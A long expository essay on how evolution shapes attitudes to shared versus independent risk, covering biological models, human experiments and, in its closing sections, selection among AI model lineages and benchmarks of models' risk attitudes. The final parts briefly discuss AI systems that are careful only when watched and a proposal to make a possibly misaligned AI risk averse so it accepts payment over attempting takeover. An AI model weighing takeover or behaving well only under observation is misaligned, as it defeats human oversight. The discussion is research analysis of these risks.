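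E[ln S] ≈ 0.01 × ln 0.03 + 0.99 × (−0.02) = −0.035 − 0.020 = −0.055.

The average risk of death is only about 3% a year, so the other 2.5 percentage points of the discount rate come from the catastrophe being shared. A milder catastrophe, with a 5% chance each year of killing half the population, also keeps growth close to zero. But average mortality is then 4.4% a year, so the shared risk adds only about one percentage point to the discount rate.

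Robson and Robalino say a rate of about 5% covers most estimates from outside the laboratory. They also argue that catastrophes with a 1% annual chance could easily have gone undetected in the geological record. They cite genetic evidence that the number of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. But this is evidence of only one catastrophe, and a 1% annual chance implies about 10,000 in a million years. The population would also have to recover at 3.5% a year, or 33-fold in a century, but the evidence suggests it stayed small for about 100,000 years.

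The milder version is easier to believe because it resembles the pattern anthropologists have suggested for hunter-gatherers, with long periods of growth and occasional crashes. Modern hunter-gatherer groups often grow by more than 2% a year, which no population could have kept up throughout prehistory. But the crashes would still have to hit most members of a type at once, since local disasters average out when a type lives in many places.

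If shared shocks affect some ages more than others, the favoured discount rate can also fall with age. This resembles the extra weight that people often give to immediate rewards. But the rate in the model depends on a person's age, not on how soon the reward will come, so the model can't explain why people make a patient plan and then abandon it.

### Luck that passes to offspring

In the models so far, an offspring's luck is independent of its parent's. Heller and Robson (2021), in *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, consider what happens when offspring share their parent's luck. For example, a forager might discover a good technique that its children copy but that unrelated foragers don't have.

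In their model, each individual has one of several possible birth rates. A newborn has the same rate as its parent, but every individual occasionally draws a new rate at random. Let r be the rate at which individuals redraw, and let qₖ be the chance of drawing birth rate xₖ. Ignoring deaths, suppose that the population grows at rate g and that a constant share pₖ of it has birth rate xₖ. This group gains members by births and by redraws, and loses members when they redraw, so

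g pₖ = xₖpₖ + r qₖ − r pₖ.

Solving for pₖ gives r qₖ/(r + g − xₖ). The growth rate is the average birth rate, Σ pₖxₖ, so

g = r Σ qₖxₖ/(r + g − xₖ).

The lucky families have more offspring, who are lucky too, so their share of the population is larger than their probability in the draw. Heller and Robson prove that g is always above the average of the possible birth rates. It is also above the highest birth rate minus r, however unlikely that highest rate is.

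In the example, each draw gives a birth rate of 5% a year with probability 10%, and zero otherwise. The average is 0.5%, which would be the growth rate if luck did not pass to offspring. The table shows the equation's solution for different values of r.

| Average time between redraws | Share of population with the high birth rate | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.5% | 0.52% |
| 5 years | 13% | 0.64% |
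| 20 years | 32% | 1.58% |
| 100 years | 82% | 4.12% |

Long shots benefit the most from lasting luck. If luck lasts 100 years on average, reducing the chance of the high birth rate from 10% to 1% lowers the growth rate only from 4.12% to 4.01%. The gamble's average birth rate is then just 0.05%, yet selection would favour it over a sure birth rate of 4%. The few winners need several generations to become a large share of the population, but after that they largely determine its growth.

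Heller and Robson conclude that selection can produce people who avoid most gambles, because extra food has diminishing returns, but who like a small chance of a very large prize. This fits the popularity of lotteries better than theories based on shared risk do. But the result requires luck that lasts for generations and a type with enough members for some of them to win. If the odds of winning were 1%, a type with 20 members would have an 82% chance of starting with no winners.

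In continuous time, separate luck loses its advantage over shared luck if descendants do not inherit their founder's luck. Suppose that individuals have a growth rate of either 0 or ln 5 for one period, with equal probability. If all descendants keep their founder's rate until the period ends, half the families multiply by 5 and the rest stay the same size, so the population triples, as it does with separate coins in the basic model. If every newborn draws its own rate instead, the population multiplies by only √5, as it does with a shared coin.

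### Small populations

In a small population, separate luck doesn't average out completely, so by Gillespie's formulas its cost moves closer to that of shared luck.

Computer simulations show how this can produce caution about separate risks. Each simulated individual gambled once in its life, receiving a payoff of 1/c with probability c and otherwise nothing, so every gamble had an average payoff of 1. Individuals inherited c from their parent, with occasional mutations, and reproduced in proportion to their payoffs. Without selection, c would average 0.5. In populations of 100, it averaged 0.69 after 950 generations, so safer gambles had an advantage. In populations of 5,000 or more, there was little or no preference.

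Caution also evolved when 16,384 individuals lived in 128 groups of 128, even when many changed groups in every generation. This group size is close to the 150 or so that some anthropologists consider typical of early human groups. Group size mattered because individuals competed only with members of their own group, and every group produced the same total number of offspring. A big winner therefore mostly displaced its neighbours. If successful groups could grow at the expense of others, the size of the whole population would matter more.

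The effect also disappeared when individuals gambled many times in their lives, or when the gamble made up only a small part of their total payoff. According to Gillespie's formulas, in a group of 150, variation reduces fitness 75 times as much when luck is shared as when it is individual. Small groups can therefore explain some caution about individual life-and-death risks, but selection against shared risks remains much stronger.

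A small population can also die out, which further favors caution about shared risk. Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues simulated a population with two forms in an environment that switches at random between good and harsh conditions. One form reproduces at a rate of 1 in good conditions and dies at a rate of 1 in harsh ones. For the other, these rates are only 0.2 and 0.1. Offspring inherit their parents' odds of taking each form.

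The growth rate is highest when about 80% of newborns have the fast form, but the risk of extinction is lowest when almost none do. Populations limited to 100 members evolved towards a proportion between these two. As the limit rose, the proportion moved closer to 80%.

The risk of extinction falls quickly with population size. If a population of N shrinks at a rate of 1 in harsh conditions, it takes about ln N units of time to fall to one member. Harsh spells last one unit on average, and the chance that a spell lasts at least ln N units is 1/N, which is 1% for a population of 100 and 0.01% for one of 10,000. A larger population also gives selection more time to favour the faster-growing strategy before the population dies out.

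Part of this result reflects how long populations last rather than competition within them. The researchers started a new population after each extinction and averaged the strategies over time. Cautious populations survived longer, so they counted for more in the average. They would also be overrepresented among real populations that an observer found alive.

The table brings the predictions together. Except where it says otherwise, the population is large and luck does not pass to offspring.

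| Timing | Age and inheritance | Risk | Predicted attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate generations | Everyone reproduces once, at the same age | Number of offspring | More cautious about shared risk |
| Continuous | Age has no effect | Birth and death rates | The same for shared and separate risk |
| Continuous | Age has no effect | Sudden disasters | More cautious about shared risk |
| Continuous | Reproduction starts at maturity | Fertility at all adult ages | More cautious about shared risk, but less so than with separate generations |
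| Continuous | Fertility varies with conditions at one age only | Fertility at that age | Seeks shared risk if that age is young enough, avoids it otherwise |
| Yearly | Survival is the same at all ages | Shared deaths | Less patient than growth and average mortality would justify |
| Continuous | Offspring inherit their parent's luck | Separate luck in birth rates | Seeks long shots |
| Separate generations | Small groups that compete internally | Rare, important separate gambles | Somewhat cautious about separate risk too |
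| Continuous | Small population that can die out | Shared good and harsh conditions | More cautious than the highest growth rate requires |

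## Tests on people

Most of the models predict that people will be more cautious when others share their luck, even if their own odds are the same. Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino tested this in *Are humans more averse to aggregate risk?* (2024), the only direct test that Robson and Robalino describe in their 2025 survey.

### Boxes and a laser

In the experiment, each participant chooses how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50. A laser then fires at a random height between 0 and 50. If it misses the stack, the participant earns a fixed amount for every box. If it hits, the participant earns nothing. The laser misses a stack of b boxes with a probability of about 1 − b/50, so average earnings are proportional to b(1 − b/50), which is highest at 25 boxes. Stacking fewer than 25 is a sign of risk aversion.

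Everyone played alone once and also played one of three versions with 30 other people:

- In the "lead" version, the participant chose one height for all 31 stacks, and a single laser fired at them all.
- In the positive version, the participant saw the stacks that the 30 others had chosen and picked a height for their own stack only. The same laser fired at everyone.
- The negative version was the same, except that the participant's stack hung from the ceiling. A low shot hit the others' stacks and a high shot hit the participant's.

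A stack of a given height has the same chance of escaping in every version, so people who care only about their own earnings should always choose the same height.

Participants stacked 19.5 boxes on average when they played alone. They stacked significantly fewer in the lead and positive versions, as the theory predicts. In the negative version they stacked slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

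The size of the effect is less clear. Robson and Robalino measure caution by assuming that people value earnings x at x^r, where a lower r means more caution. They give an r of 0.738 for people playing alone and report that it fell by 0.0118 in the lead version. Someone with exponent r should stack 50r/(1 + r) boxes, so that fall means stacking only about a fifth of a box fewer. They say the fall is similar to the difference in risk aversion between men and women. But Crosetto and Filippin (2017), in *The Sound of Others*, report that the task from which Oprea and Robalino adapted theirs usually shows no gender gap, so the comparison doesn't show that the effect is large. The figure could also be a misprint for 0.118, which would mean about two boxes fewer.

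The exponent of 0.738 is compatible with the average stack of 19.5 boxes if 0.738 is an average of individual participants' exponents. A single person with that exponent should stack 21 boxes. But if half the participants stacked 12 boxes and half stacked 27, the average stack would be 19.5, and their exponents of 0.32 and 1.17 would average about 0.75.

### How large an effect the theory predicts

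Suppose each box is worth 1 unit, everyone has 10 units besides their winnings, and the 30 others each stack 20 boxes. Suppose also that a participant wants to maximize the expected ratio of their own total to the others' average, as in the theory of relative fitness.

In the positive version, the laser misses the others with probability 0.6, leaving them with 30 units each. Otherwise they have 10. If the participant stacks b boxes, with b below 20, there is also a probability of (20 − b)/50 that the laser hits the others' stacks but not the participant's. The boxes therefore add

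b × [0.6/30 + (20 − b)/50 × 1/10] = 0.06b − 0.002b²

to the expected ratio. This is highest at 15 boxes, and no stack taller than 20 does better. In the negative version, the best stack is 30. It hangs down exactly to the top of the others' stacks, so the laser always hits either the participant's stack or everyone else's, but never both.

The ratio is not useful in the lead version because all 31 people always end up with the same amount. The rule for long-run growth still applies, and the number of boxes, b, that maximizes (1 − b/50) ln(1 + b/10) is 19.

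| Version | Best stack in the example | Observed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 25 | 19.5 on average |
| Lead | 19 | Significantly lower than alone |
| Positive | 15 | Significantly lower than alone |
| Negative | 30 | Slightly higher than alone, not significant |

The smaller response in the negative version therefore fits the theory, which in this example predicts a change half as large as in the positive version. But if the reported exponent is right, the effect in the lead version is far smaller than the example suggests. One reason may be that only 30 strangers in a laboratory shared the luck. Robson and Robalino acknowledge that in a large population, sharing luck with so few people would have a negligible effect on what selection favours. They suggest that people may apply a rule of thumb that evolved for risks shared by many more.

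### Responsibility and imitation

Participants in the lead version may have been cautious because they were gambling with other people's money. Ballyk (2025), in *Preference Aggregation in Social Choice Under Risk*, found that over a third of people who chose for themselves and someone else were willing to take the other person's attitude to risk into account. This would make stacks shorter on average if people believed that others were more cautious than themselves. In the three experiments in *Decision makers use social information to update their preferences*, however, people chose for others as they did for themselves. Responsibility also can't explain the result of the positive version, because the participant's choice affected nobody else.

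People in the positive version could have copied the stacks they saw. Chmura, Nguyen and Biermann (2026) found in *Evolutionarily optimal risk aversion* that people adjust their own risk aversion when they learn about others' risky choices. But simple imitation should have had the same effect in the negative version, where participants also saw the others' stacks, and they weren't more cautious there.

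The negative version doesn't rule out imitation by people who dislike earning less than others. When one laser fires at everyone, two people with equal stacks always earn the same, so copying prevents envy. Copying doesn't have this effect when one of the stacks hangs from the ceiling. An upside-down stack is also harder to compare with the others, which may have made people less likely to copy. Different people played the positive and negative versions, so the best evidence would be a direct comparison of the two groups. A significant change in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ.

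### A shared bomb that made people bolder

Crosetto and Filippin had already run a similar experiment and found the opposite. Their participants collected up to 100 boxes by clicking once for each, and earned 10 cents a box unless they had collected the one that contained a bomb. There were three groups, with about 90 people in each:

| Condition | Average number of boxes |
|---|---|
| Earmuffs, a separate draw for each person | 47.1 |
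| No earmuffs, a separate draw for each person | 50.3 |
| No earmuffs, one draw for everyone | 56.5 |

People without earmuffs could hear the others clicking. The difference between the last two groups is significant (p = 0.003). Fewer than 30% of participants were risk averse when the draw was shared. Each person's choice affected only their own earnings, as in Oprea and Robalino's positive version.

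Crosetto and Filippin attribute the result to conformity. Clicks are easier to notice than silence, so people may overestimate how many boxes others are collecting. Collecting more themselves can keep them from falling behind when the bomb is shared, but not when each person has a separate bomb.

The result has two weaknesses. People in the shared-draw group described themselves as more willing to take risks, so they may have been bolder to begin with, although the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The whole effect also came from women, for whom the shared draw increased the number of boxes collected by about 14 more than it did for men. Neither conformity nor the evolutionary theory obviously explains why men didn't respond.

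Conformity could still explain both experiments if Oprea and Robalino's participants saw cautious stacks while Crosetto and Filippin's imagined bold ones. Researchers could test this by showing people very tall stacks in the positive version. People should then stack more boxes than they do alone if they are conforming, but still fewer if they dislike shared luck. In the numerical example, raising the others' stacks from 20 to 35 raises the best response only from 15 to 19, well below 25.

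### Groups that could pool their luck

Other experiments compare shared and separate luck in games about cooperation. Vesely and Wengström (2025), in *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas*, put 160 people in groups of four. In each round, players divided 20 tokens between a private project and a group project. In the versions with risk, a player's investments had a 25% chance of paying off. When an investment paid off, each token in the private project returned 4 tokens to its owner, and each token in the group project returned 2 to every member.

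If all four players give everything to the group, each earns 40 tokens on average. The chance that the group gets nothing is about 32% (0.75⁴) when each player has a separate draw and 75% when one draw decides for everyone. Players who dislike risk therefore have an extra reason to contribute when draws are separate, just as foragers have more reason to share food when their catches are independent.

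Contributions were not significantly higher with separate luck, although the experiment could detect only effects of medium size or larger. Vesely and Wengström cite a 2024 study by Bilancini and colleagues that also found no difference, and a 2011 study by Corazzini and Sugden in which people cooperated more when luck was shared. These games suggest that people often overlook the benefits of pooling independent risks, even when they know the risks are independent. They don't measure whether people dislike sharing their luck, because players couldn't choose a smaller gamble.

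### Why people own so few stocks

The stock market provides evidence from larger stakes. People invest far less in stocks than their risk aversion in other situations implies, although stocks have returned much more on average than safe assets. Economists call this the equity premium puzzle. Robson and Orr (2021), in *Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity*, suggest that a crash is a shared risk, so people who evolved to fear shared risks would avoid stocks more than their attitude to private gambles suggests.

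A standard approximation shows how this would work. An investor with constant relative risk aversion ρ should put a share of wealth into stocks equal to

(average return above the safe rate)/(ρ × variance of returns).

Suppose stocks return 5 percentage points more than safe assets, with a standard deviation of 20%. The best share of wealth to put in stocks is then 0.05/(0.04ρ), or 1.25/ρ. If offspring increase with the square root of wealth, ρ is ½ for separate risks and 1 for shared ones, so treating stocks as a shared risk halves the best share from 250% to 125%. Both shares would still require borrowing. Someone who puts half their wealth into stocks behaves as if ρ were 2.5.

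Multiplying the extra term in Robson and Samuelson's formula, f′/f, by wealth gives the percentage by which offspring increase when wealth rises by 1%. If each extra unit of wealth adds fewer offspring than the one before, starting from the first unit, this percentage is never above 1. So in the basic model, sharing luck can raise ρ by at most 1. It can add more for people close to a subsistence level below which they have no offspring, but most investors are not that close to it.

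Robson and Orr claim only that their theory may help explain the puzzle. Their first model covers a single investment decision, and in their second, people also choose between present and future consumption. The second model matters because standard models use one number for both caution about risk and reluctance to let consumption change over time. If that number is high enough to explain why people avoid stocks, it can imply unrealistic saving behaviour. In Robson and Orr's second model, investors avoid stocks but still make reasonable trade-offs over time.

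There are several rival explanations:

- Gregory Mankiw's *The Equity Premium and the Concentration of Aggregate Shocks* suggests that economic shocks threaten everyone in advance but end up hurting only a few people badly. A recession that lowers total consumption by 1% might take half the consumption of one person in fifty. For someone with a ρ of 3, the risk of being that person is about three times as bad as a certain loss of 1%.
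- Investors may fear rare economic disasters or lasting changes in growth, which *Rare Events and Long-Run Risks* combines in one account.
- Under myopic loss aversion, investors are loss averse and check their stocks too often. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, note that many studies support this idea, but that recent evidence suggests it applies only in highly artificial settings.

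Mankiw's explanation is almost the reverse of Robson and Orr's, since people in his model would be better off if everyone shared the losses equally. Low investment in stocks fits all these theories, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. It would be stronger evidence if people demanded a higher return from stocks than from a private investment with the same odds and the same connection to the rest of their income.

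### Many deaths at once

If people especially fear shared risks, they should prefer many small accidents to one large disaster that kills the same number on average. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of this preference, which they call catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results they list, 3 show catastrophe aversion, 13 show the opposite and 3 are mixed.

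In one problem, people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. Under one, exactly 400 die. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the results as deaths, 78% of people chose the gamble, but when they described the same results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. In a 1983 study by Baruch Fischhoff that varied the numbers of deaths and their probabilities, at least 70% of people consistently chose the gamble.

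These results seem to contradict Hanson's suggestion that evolution explains why people worry more about war and plague than about car accidents. But most of the disasters are too small to test it. In a country of 300 million people, 600 deaths hardly affect long-run growth, whether they happen together or separately. Even an enormous disaster can make little difference if it is unlikely enough. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million Americans die with the certain death of 200. If the population is 300 million, the larger disaster lowers the long-run growth rate by

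0.000001 × ln 3 ≈ 0.0000011,

compared with about 0.0000007 for the certain deaths. Selection would count the disaster as only about 1.6 times as bad.

The surveys are stronger evidence against the idea that people apply an instinct from life in small groups to any group they hear about. If the 600 people were an entire lineage, the gamble would have a two-thirds chance of ending it, while the other programme would always leave 200 survivors. Yet most people choose the gamble when the outcomes are described as deaths. The questions are also hypothetical, and people answer as planners whose own lives aren't at risk.

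People can have good reasons to prefer shared danger. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and have four planes to choose from, one of which is defective. If they fly separately, one will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that nobody dies and a 25% chance that all four die, leaving nobody to grieve. Each person's risk is 25% either way. Fairness can also favour a shared fate, because everyone then gets the same result. Fairness tends to work against the aversion to shared risk that the evolutionary theory predicts, and it can't explain the caution in Oprea and Robalino's lead version, where everyone earned the same amount as everyone else whatever the participant chose.

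Experience also affects people's answers. Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara changed how people answered the disease question by first showing them different patterns of death tolls, which would be harder to do if people had a fixed instinct about shared deaths.

### Correlation without other people

People can also respond to correlation when nobody else is involved. Suppose option A pays the number of dollars shown on a die. Option B pays one dollar more than the number shown, except that it pays $1 on a six. Both options pay each amount from $1 to $6 with equal probability, so someone who cares only about the odds will be indifferent. But B pays $1 more than A on five of the six faces, and $5 less on a six. Regret theory holds that people compare what they got with what they would have got from the other option, and that large differences matter disproportionately, so it predicts that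 they will choose A.

*Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026), published in the *International Economic Review*, measured this kind of sensitivity to correlation. On average, choices went against regret theory, which in the die example would mean preferring B. Most participants showed no sensitivity, and a minority produced the overall pattern. Their sensitivity was partly deliberate and partly a result of which payoffs they happened to compare.

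One person's results at different times can also be correlated. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, found that people on average dislike it when good results at one time tend to go with good results at another, and bad with bad. This dislike could affect decisions about saving, but it differs from wanting one's luck to be separate from other people's.

People may not even notice correlations that affect their own money. Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016), in *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, gave participants pairs of investment problems that allowed the same final returns but used assets with different correlations. The participants should have chosen the same returns in both problems, but they often treated correlated assets as independent or split their money equally between the assets. This is a problem for Robson and Orr's explanation if investors have to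 work out for themselves that stocks are a shared risk, but less of one if news of a crash is enough to trigger an inherited fear.

The differences between individuals in the 2026 study also suggest that Oprea and Robalino's experiment would be better analysed person by person than by the average alone. Heller and Nehama's model predicts that some people will be much more cautious than others about shared gambles, but that people will not differ in their attitudes to separate ones. A small average change could mean that everyone responded slightly or that a few people responded strongly, and only the second would fit the model.

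## Risk attitudes in AI lineages with many copies

A company can copy an AI model exactly and run thousands of copies at once, all with the same attitude to risk. These copies fit the biologists' simplest model, in which a type passes on its rule for choosing between gambles unchanged, more closely than any human population does. The theory of shared and separate luck might therefore help predict which AI systems will become common. So far, researchers have measured how AI systems choose and how similar their choices are. Claims about which attitudes selection will favour among them are still inferences from the biological models.

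### When selection among AI systems resembles natural selection

Selection can shape attitudes to risk only if lineages differ in those attitudes and something that affects risk-taking passes from one copy to the next. This can be a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a prompt (written instructions that users share), or a design that engineers reuse. Weights preserve an attitude to risk best, since computers copy them without error, while a new model with an old design may choose quite differently after new training.

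For now, people do most of the selecting. Companies decide which models get computing power, and customers decide which ones to pay for. If they judge models only by results, a lineage that gambles and wins gains copies, as in nature. If they also look at how a model makes decisions, they may drop a reckless one before it loses.

Success must also compound, so that a lineage that doubles this month starts next month from the doubled number. If a developer replaces all its models twice a year regardless of which ones had spread, there may be too few rounds of multiplication for the geometric mean to matter.

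Training is also a kind of selection, but it usually resembles selection under idiosyncratic risk. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training program adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more common, usually aiming for the highest average reward. Rewards from separate attempts add up, so a zero on one attempt doesn't cancel the others. Training therefore favours an even gamble on 0 or 10, which averages 5, over a sure reward of 4.

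Developers can train a model to improve its worst results instead of its average, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method for doing so. If only the worst tenth of results counted, the gamble on 0 or 10 would be worth nothing and the model should take the sure 4. The paper's own method trains a single model that takes the desired level of caution as an input, so users can change that level without retraining.

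### Doubling or halving

Suppose each copy in a lineage can either grow by 10% a period or take a gamble with equal chances of doubling and halving. A copy might grow by earning enough to pay for more computing power. The gamble has an arithmetic mean of 1.25 and a geometric mean of √(2 × ½), or 1. Copies that gamble therefore grow by 25% a period if their luck is separate, but not at all in the long run if they share it.

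Copies could share their luck because they all have the same flaw, because one attack works on all of them, or because the price of computing power changes. Their luck could be separate because they work for different customers. Suppose luck is common to all copies in a fraction q of periods and independent in the rest. If every copy gambles, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

(1 − q) ln 1.25 + q ln 1.

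If every copy plays safe, the growth rate is ln 1.1. The two are equal when

q = 1 − ln 1.1/ln 1.25 ≈ 0.57,

so a lineage whose copies all choose alike does better with the safe option once more than about 57% of periods bring common luck.

A lineage can do better still if its copies choose at random whether to gamble. If a fraction *a* of them gambles, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.1 + 0.15*a* when luck is separate. When luck is common, it grows by a factor of 1.1 + 0.9*a* in a good period and 1.1 − 0.6*a* in a bad one. The table gives the value of *a* that maximizes long-run growth.

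| Share of periods with common luck | Growth factor, all gamble | Growth factor, all play safe | Best share gambling | Growth factor, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 100% | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 98% | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 59% | 1.14 |
| 0.57 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 52% | 1.14 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 41% | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 31% | 1.12 |

Some copies should gamble even when all copies always share the same luck. At the break-even point of 0.57, a lineage with the best mix of copies that gamble and copies that don't would be about 34 times as large after 100 periods as one whose copies all made the same choice.

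For this to work, each copy must make its own random draw, and new copies must inherit the probability of gambling rather than the choice itself, as in the matching model. Software can do both easily. If all the copies used the same random number, they would all make the same choice and the lineage would lose the benefit.

### Evidence that AI systems err together

How much luck AI systems share depends partly on whether they make the same mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. The group included Andrew Lo, who also helped develop the matching model. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. They then estimated how strongly each model's trades responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and subtracted that response from the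 trades.

The remaining parts of the trades were correlated across models, more strongly between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The trend with capability is based on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance (p = 0.001) suggests.

The remaining parts of the trades had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010. By Frank and Slatkin's formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models.

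Shared behaviour isn't always harmful. In simulated markets, prices stayed closer to true value when Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with copies of a language model. But when they gave all the traders comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the average pricing error with only language models trading rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The copies received the same false information, so their mistakes didn't cancel out.

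These experiments measure trades and prices, not the growth of lineages. A shared mistake counts as shared luck, as in the copies example, only if it changes how many copies run later. If copies' luck in the doubling-or-halving gamble had a correlation of 0.48 in every period, for example, the growth factor for a lineage of gamblers would be √(1.5625 − 0.5625 × 0.48), or about 1.14, still above the 1.10 of the safe option. Playing safe would be better only if the correlation were above 0.63. Copies of one model probably make more similar mistakes than seven different models do, but they may work on very different tasks, so the actual correlation could be higher or lower than 0.48.

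### A model of AI systems that design their successors

The closest existing theory of selection among AI systems is structured like Robson's formula but doesn't include shared luck. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers a tree of programs, each of which designs possible successors with certain probabilities. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give its successors.

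Harris calculates a lineage's growth by averaging fitness over all its programs in each generation and multiplying these averages across generations. The long-run growth factor, which he calls the lineage exponent, is therefore a geometric mean over time of arithmetic means within each generation. But he doesn't derive any attitude to risk from this. In his model, each program's fitness is fixed and no good or bad years affect a whole lineage at once, so the averages change only because new programs replace old ones.

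In this model, fitness doesn't have to rise, because programs could keep designing successors worse than themselves. The main positive result depends on "locked" copies, which make only exact copies of themselves. If every program has at least some fixed chance of producing one, and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest level any program can reach.

If copies shared their luck, the theory would presumably have to replace the highest fitness with the highest long-run growth rate. In the copies example, a locked program that always gambles has an average of 1.25, so it would take over if each program's fitness were fixed at its average. But if all its copies shared their luck, it wouldn't grow in the long run, and a locked program that always played safe would overtake it.

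Programs that design their successors could also choose their successors' attitude to risk, without the long history of gambles that Hanson and Shulman argued about. In Harris's model, if people reward programs both for being useful and for deceiving people into thinking they are useful, both traits reach their maximum. By the same logic, people who reward AI systems for seeming careful may get systems that are careful mainly when someone is watching.

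### Pressures towards gambling

Even when luck is shared, several features of the AI industry could favour lineages that take risks. If the best model attracts most of the customers, a developer may need an outstanding result more than a good average, as in the tournament of ten. This favours taking risks whose outcomes don't also affect rival lineages.

How well a style of risk-taking works can depend on the competition. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six leading models in a card game. It found that the models won about equally often against copies of themselves, but that their returns were unequal when they played each other. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 17% of hands against its copies and 8% against other models, but its average winning hand brought in 28 chips against its copies and 163 against other models.

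Gambling also becomes more attractive when someone else pays for the losses. Suppose customers, insurers or the public bear a share s of any loss in the copies example. A bad result then multiplies the lineage by (1 + s)/2 instead of ½, and the geometric mean of the gamble rises to

√(2 × (1 + s)/2) = √(1 + s).

This is above 1.1 when s is above 0.21, so a lineage that passes on more than 21% of its losses grows faster by gambling than by playing safe, even if all its copies share the same luck. The gamble is no better for society as a whole, because others bear the losses the lineage passes on.

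Training can add to this pressure. If a task gives a reward only for passing a test, a model whose safe solution is certain to fail loses no reward by trying a risky one. It is in the same position as a hungry bird that can't survive the night on the food it is sure to get. So training for the highest average reward can produce caution or boldness, depending on how the reward varies with the result.

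### Risk attitudes of current models

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure number of tokens in a game and a 50% chance of winning 20. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 as worth 9.29 and GPT-5.6 as worth 9.49. The last figure amounts to risk neutrality, since the gamble pays 10 tokens on average and the test, which used whole numbers of tokens, could only show that the model switched from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10.

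The researchers suggest that newer models are closer to risk-neutral because they more often choose by calculating the average payoff. Older models were also closer to risk-neutral when they could reason before answering or see all the choices together. Risk neutrality fits the usual aim of training, although the experiment doesn't show that training caused it. The models don't seem to maximize the geometric mean. If the tokens were all a model had, that rule would give a value of zero to any gamble that might pay nothing.

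When the gambles were in dollars instead, the models became more risk-averse as the stakes grew. Each gamble paid either 50% more or 50% less than its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average to avoid the smallest gamble and about 15% to avoid the largest. GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8%. The geometric mean of these gambles is always 13% below the average, so a rule based on it alone would not make the share given up rise with the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from human writing to be more careful with large sums, or that later training made them cautious when more is at stake.

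Some models were also more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. Opus 5 valued the token gamble at 9.10 for itself and 7.98 for a human. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the figures were 9.60 and 7.76. GPT-5.6 valued the gamble equally for both.

Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of 13 more realistic scenarios, while most other models were close to risk neutral. In one scenario, it chose a pension fund with a steady return over one that would return either 12% or 2% a year for a decade. Its explanation included the geometric mean of the two possible returns. That would be the right average if the return varied from year to year, but here a single draw set the return for all ten years. A model can evidently learn arguments about long-run growth from text, without any selection among its ancestors.

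Mikaelson and colleagues repeated each choice 50 times, so their results also show how much copies of a model would differ. The estimated value of the token gamble had a standard deviation below 0.04 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, compared with 0.31 for Opus 5. Copies of the first three would therefore nearly always make the same choice, and their lineages would miss the benefits of a mix of choices unless someone added randomness.

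Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, such as a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. All twelve models were risk averse, to different degrees. They seemed more cautious than the models in the token game, perhaps because they had to answer with a single letter, without working through the problem first, or because the descriptions drew attention to risk.

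Such differences between tests make it hard to give any model a single level of risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to a different place in the list could change how strongly a model preferred it. But differences between models may be more stable than each model's level. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models keep their relative position across very different tasks, and selection among models requires consistent differences of this kind.

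### Training AI systems to avoid risk

Developers can also try to set a model's attitude to risk directly. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend that companies make AI systems risk averse about resources such as money and computing power. This is meant as protection in case a system turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers didn't intend. Such a system might try to seize control from people, but if it is sufficiently risk averse, people could pay it to cooperate instead.

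Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If it is risk neutral, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill propose a utility function that levels off, such as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility never exceeds 1, so an attempted takeover is worth at most 0.5, however large the prize. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars, it will cooperate when

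0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires x to exceed 100 ln 51, or about $393. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that equals about 10 cents a day. An AI 10,000 times less risk averse would need about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be less than its work is worth.

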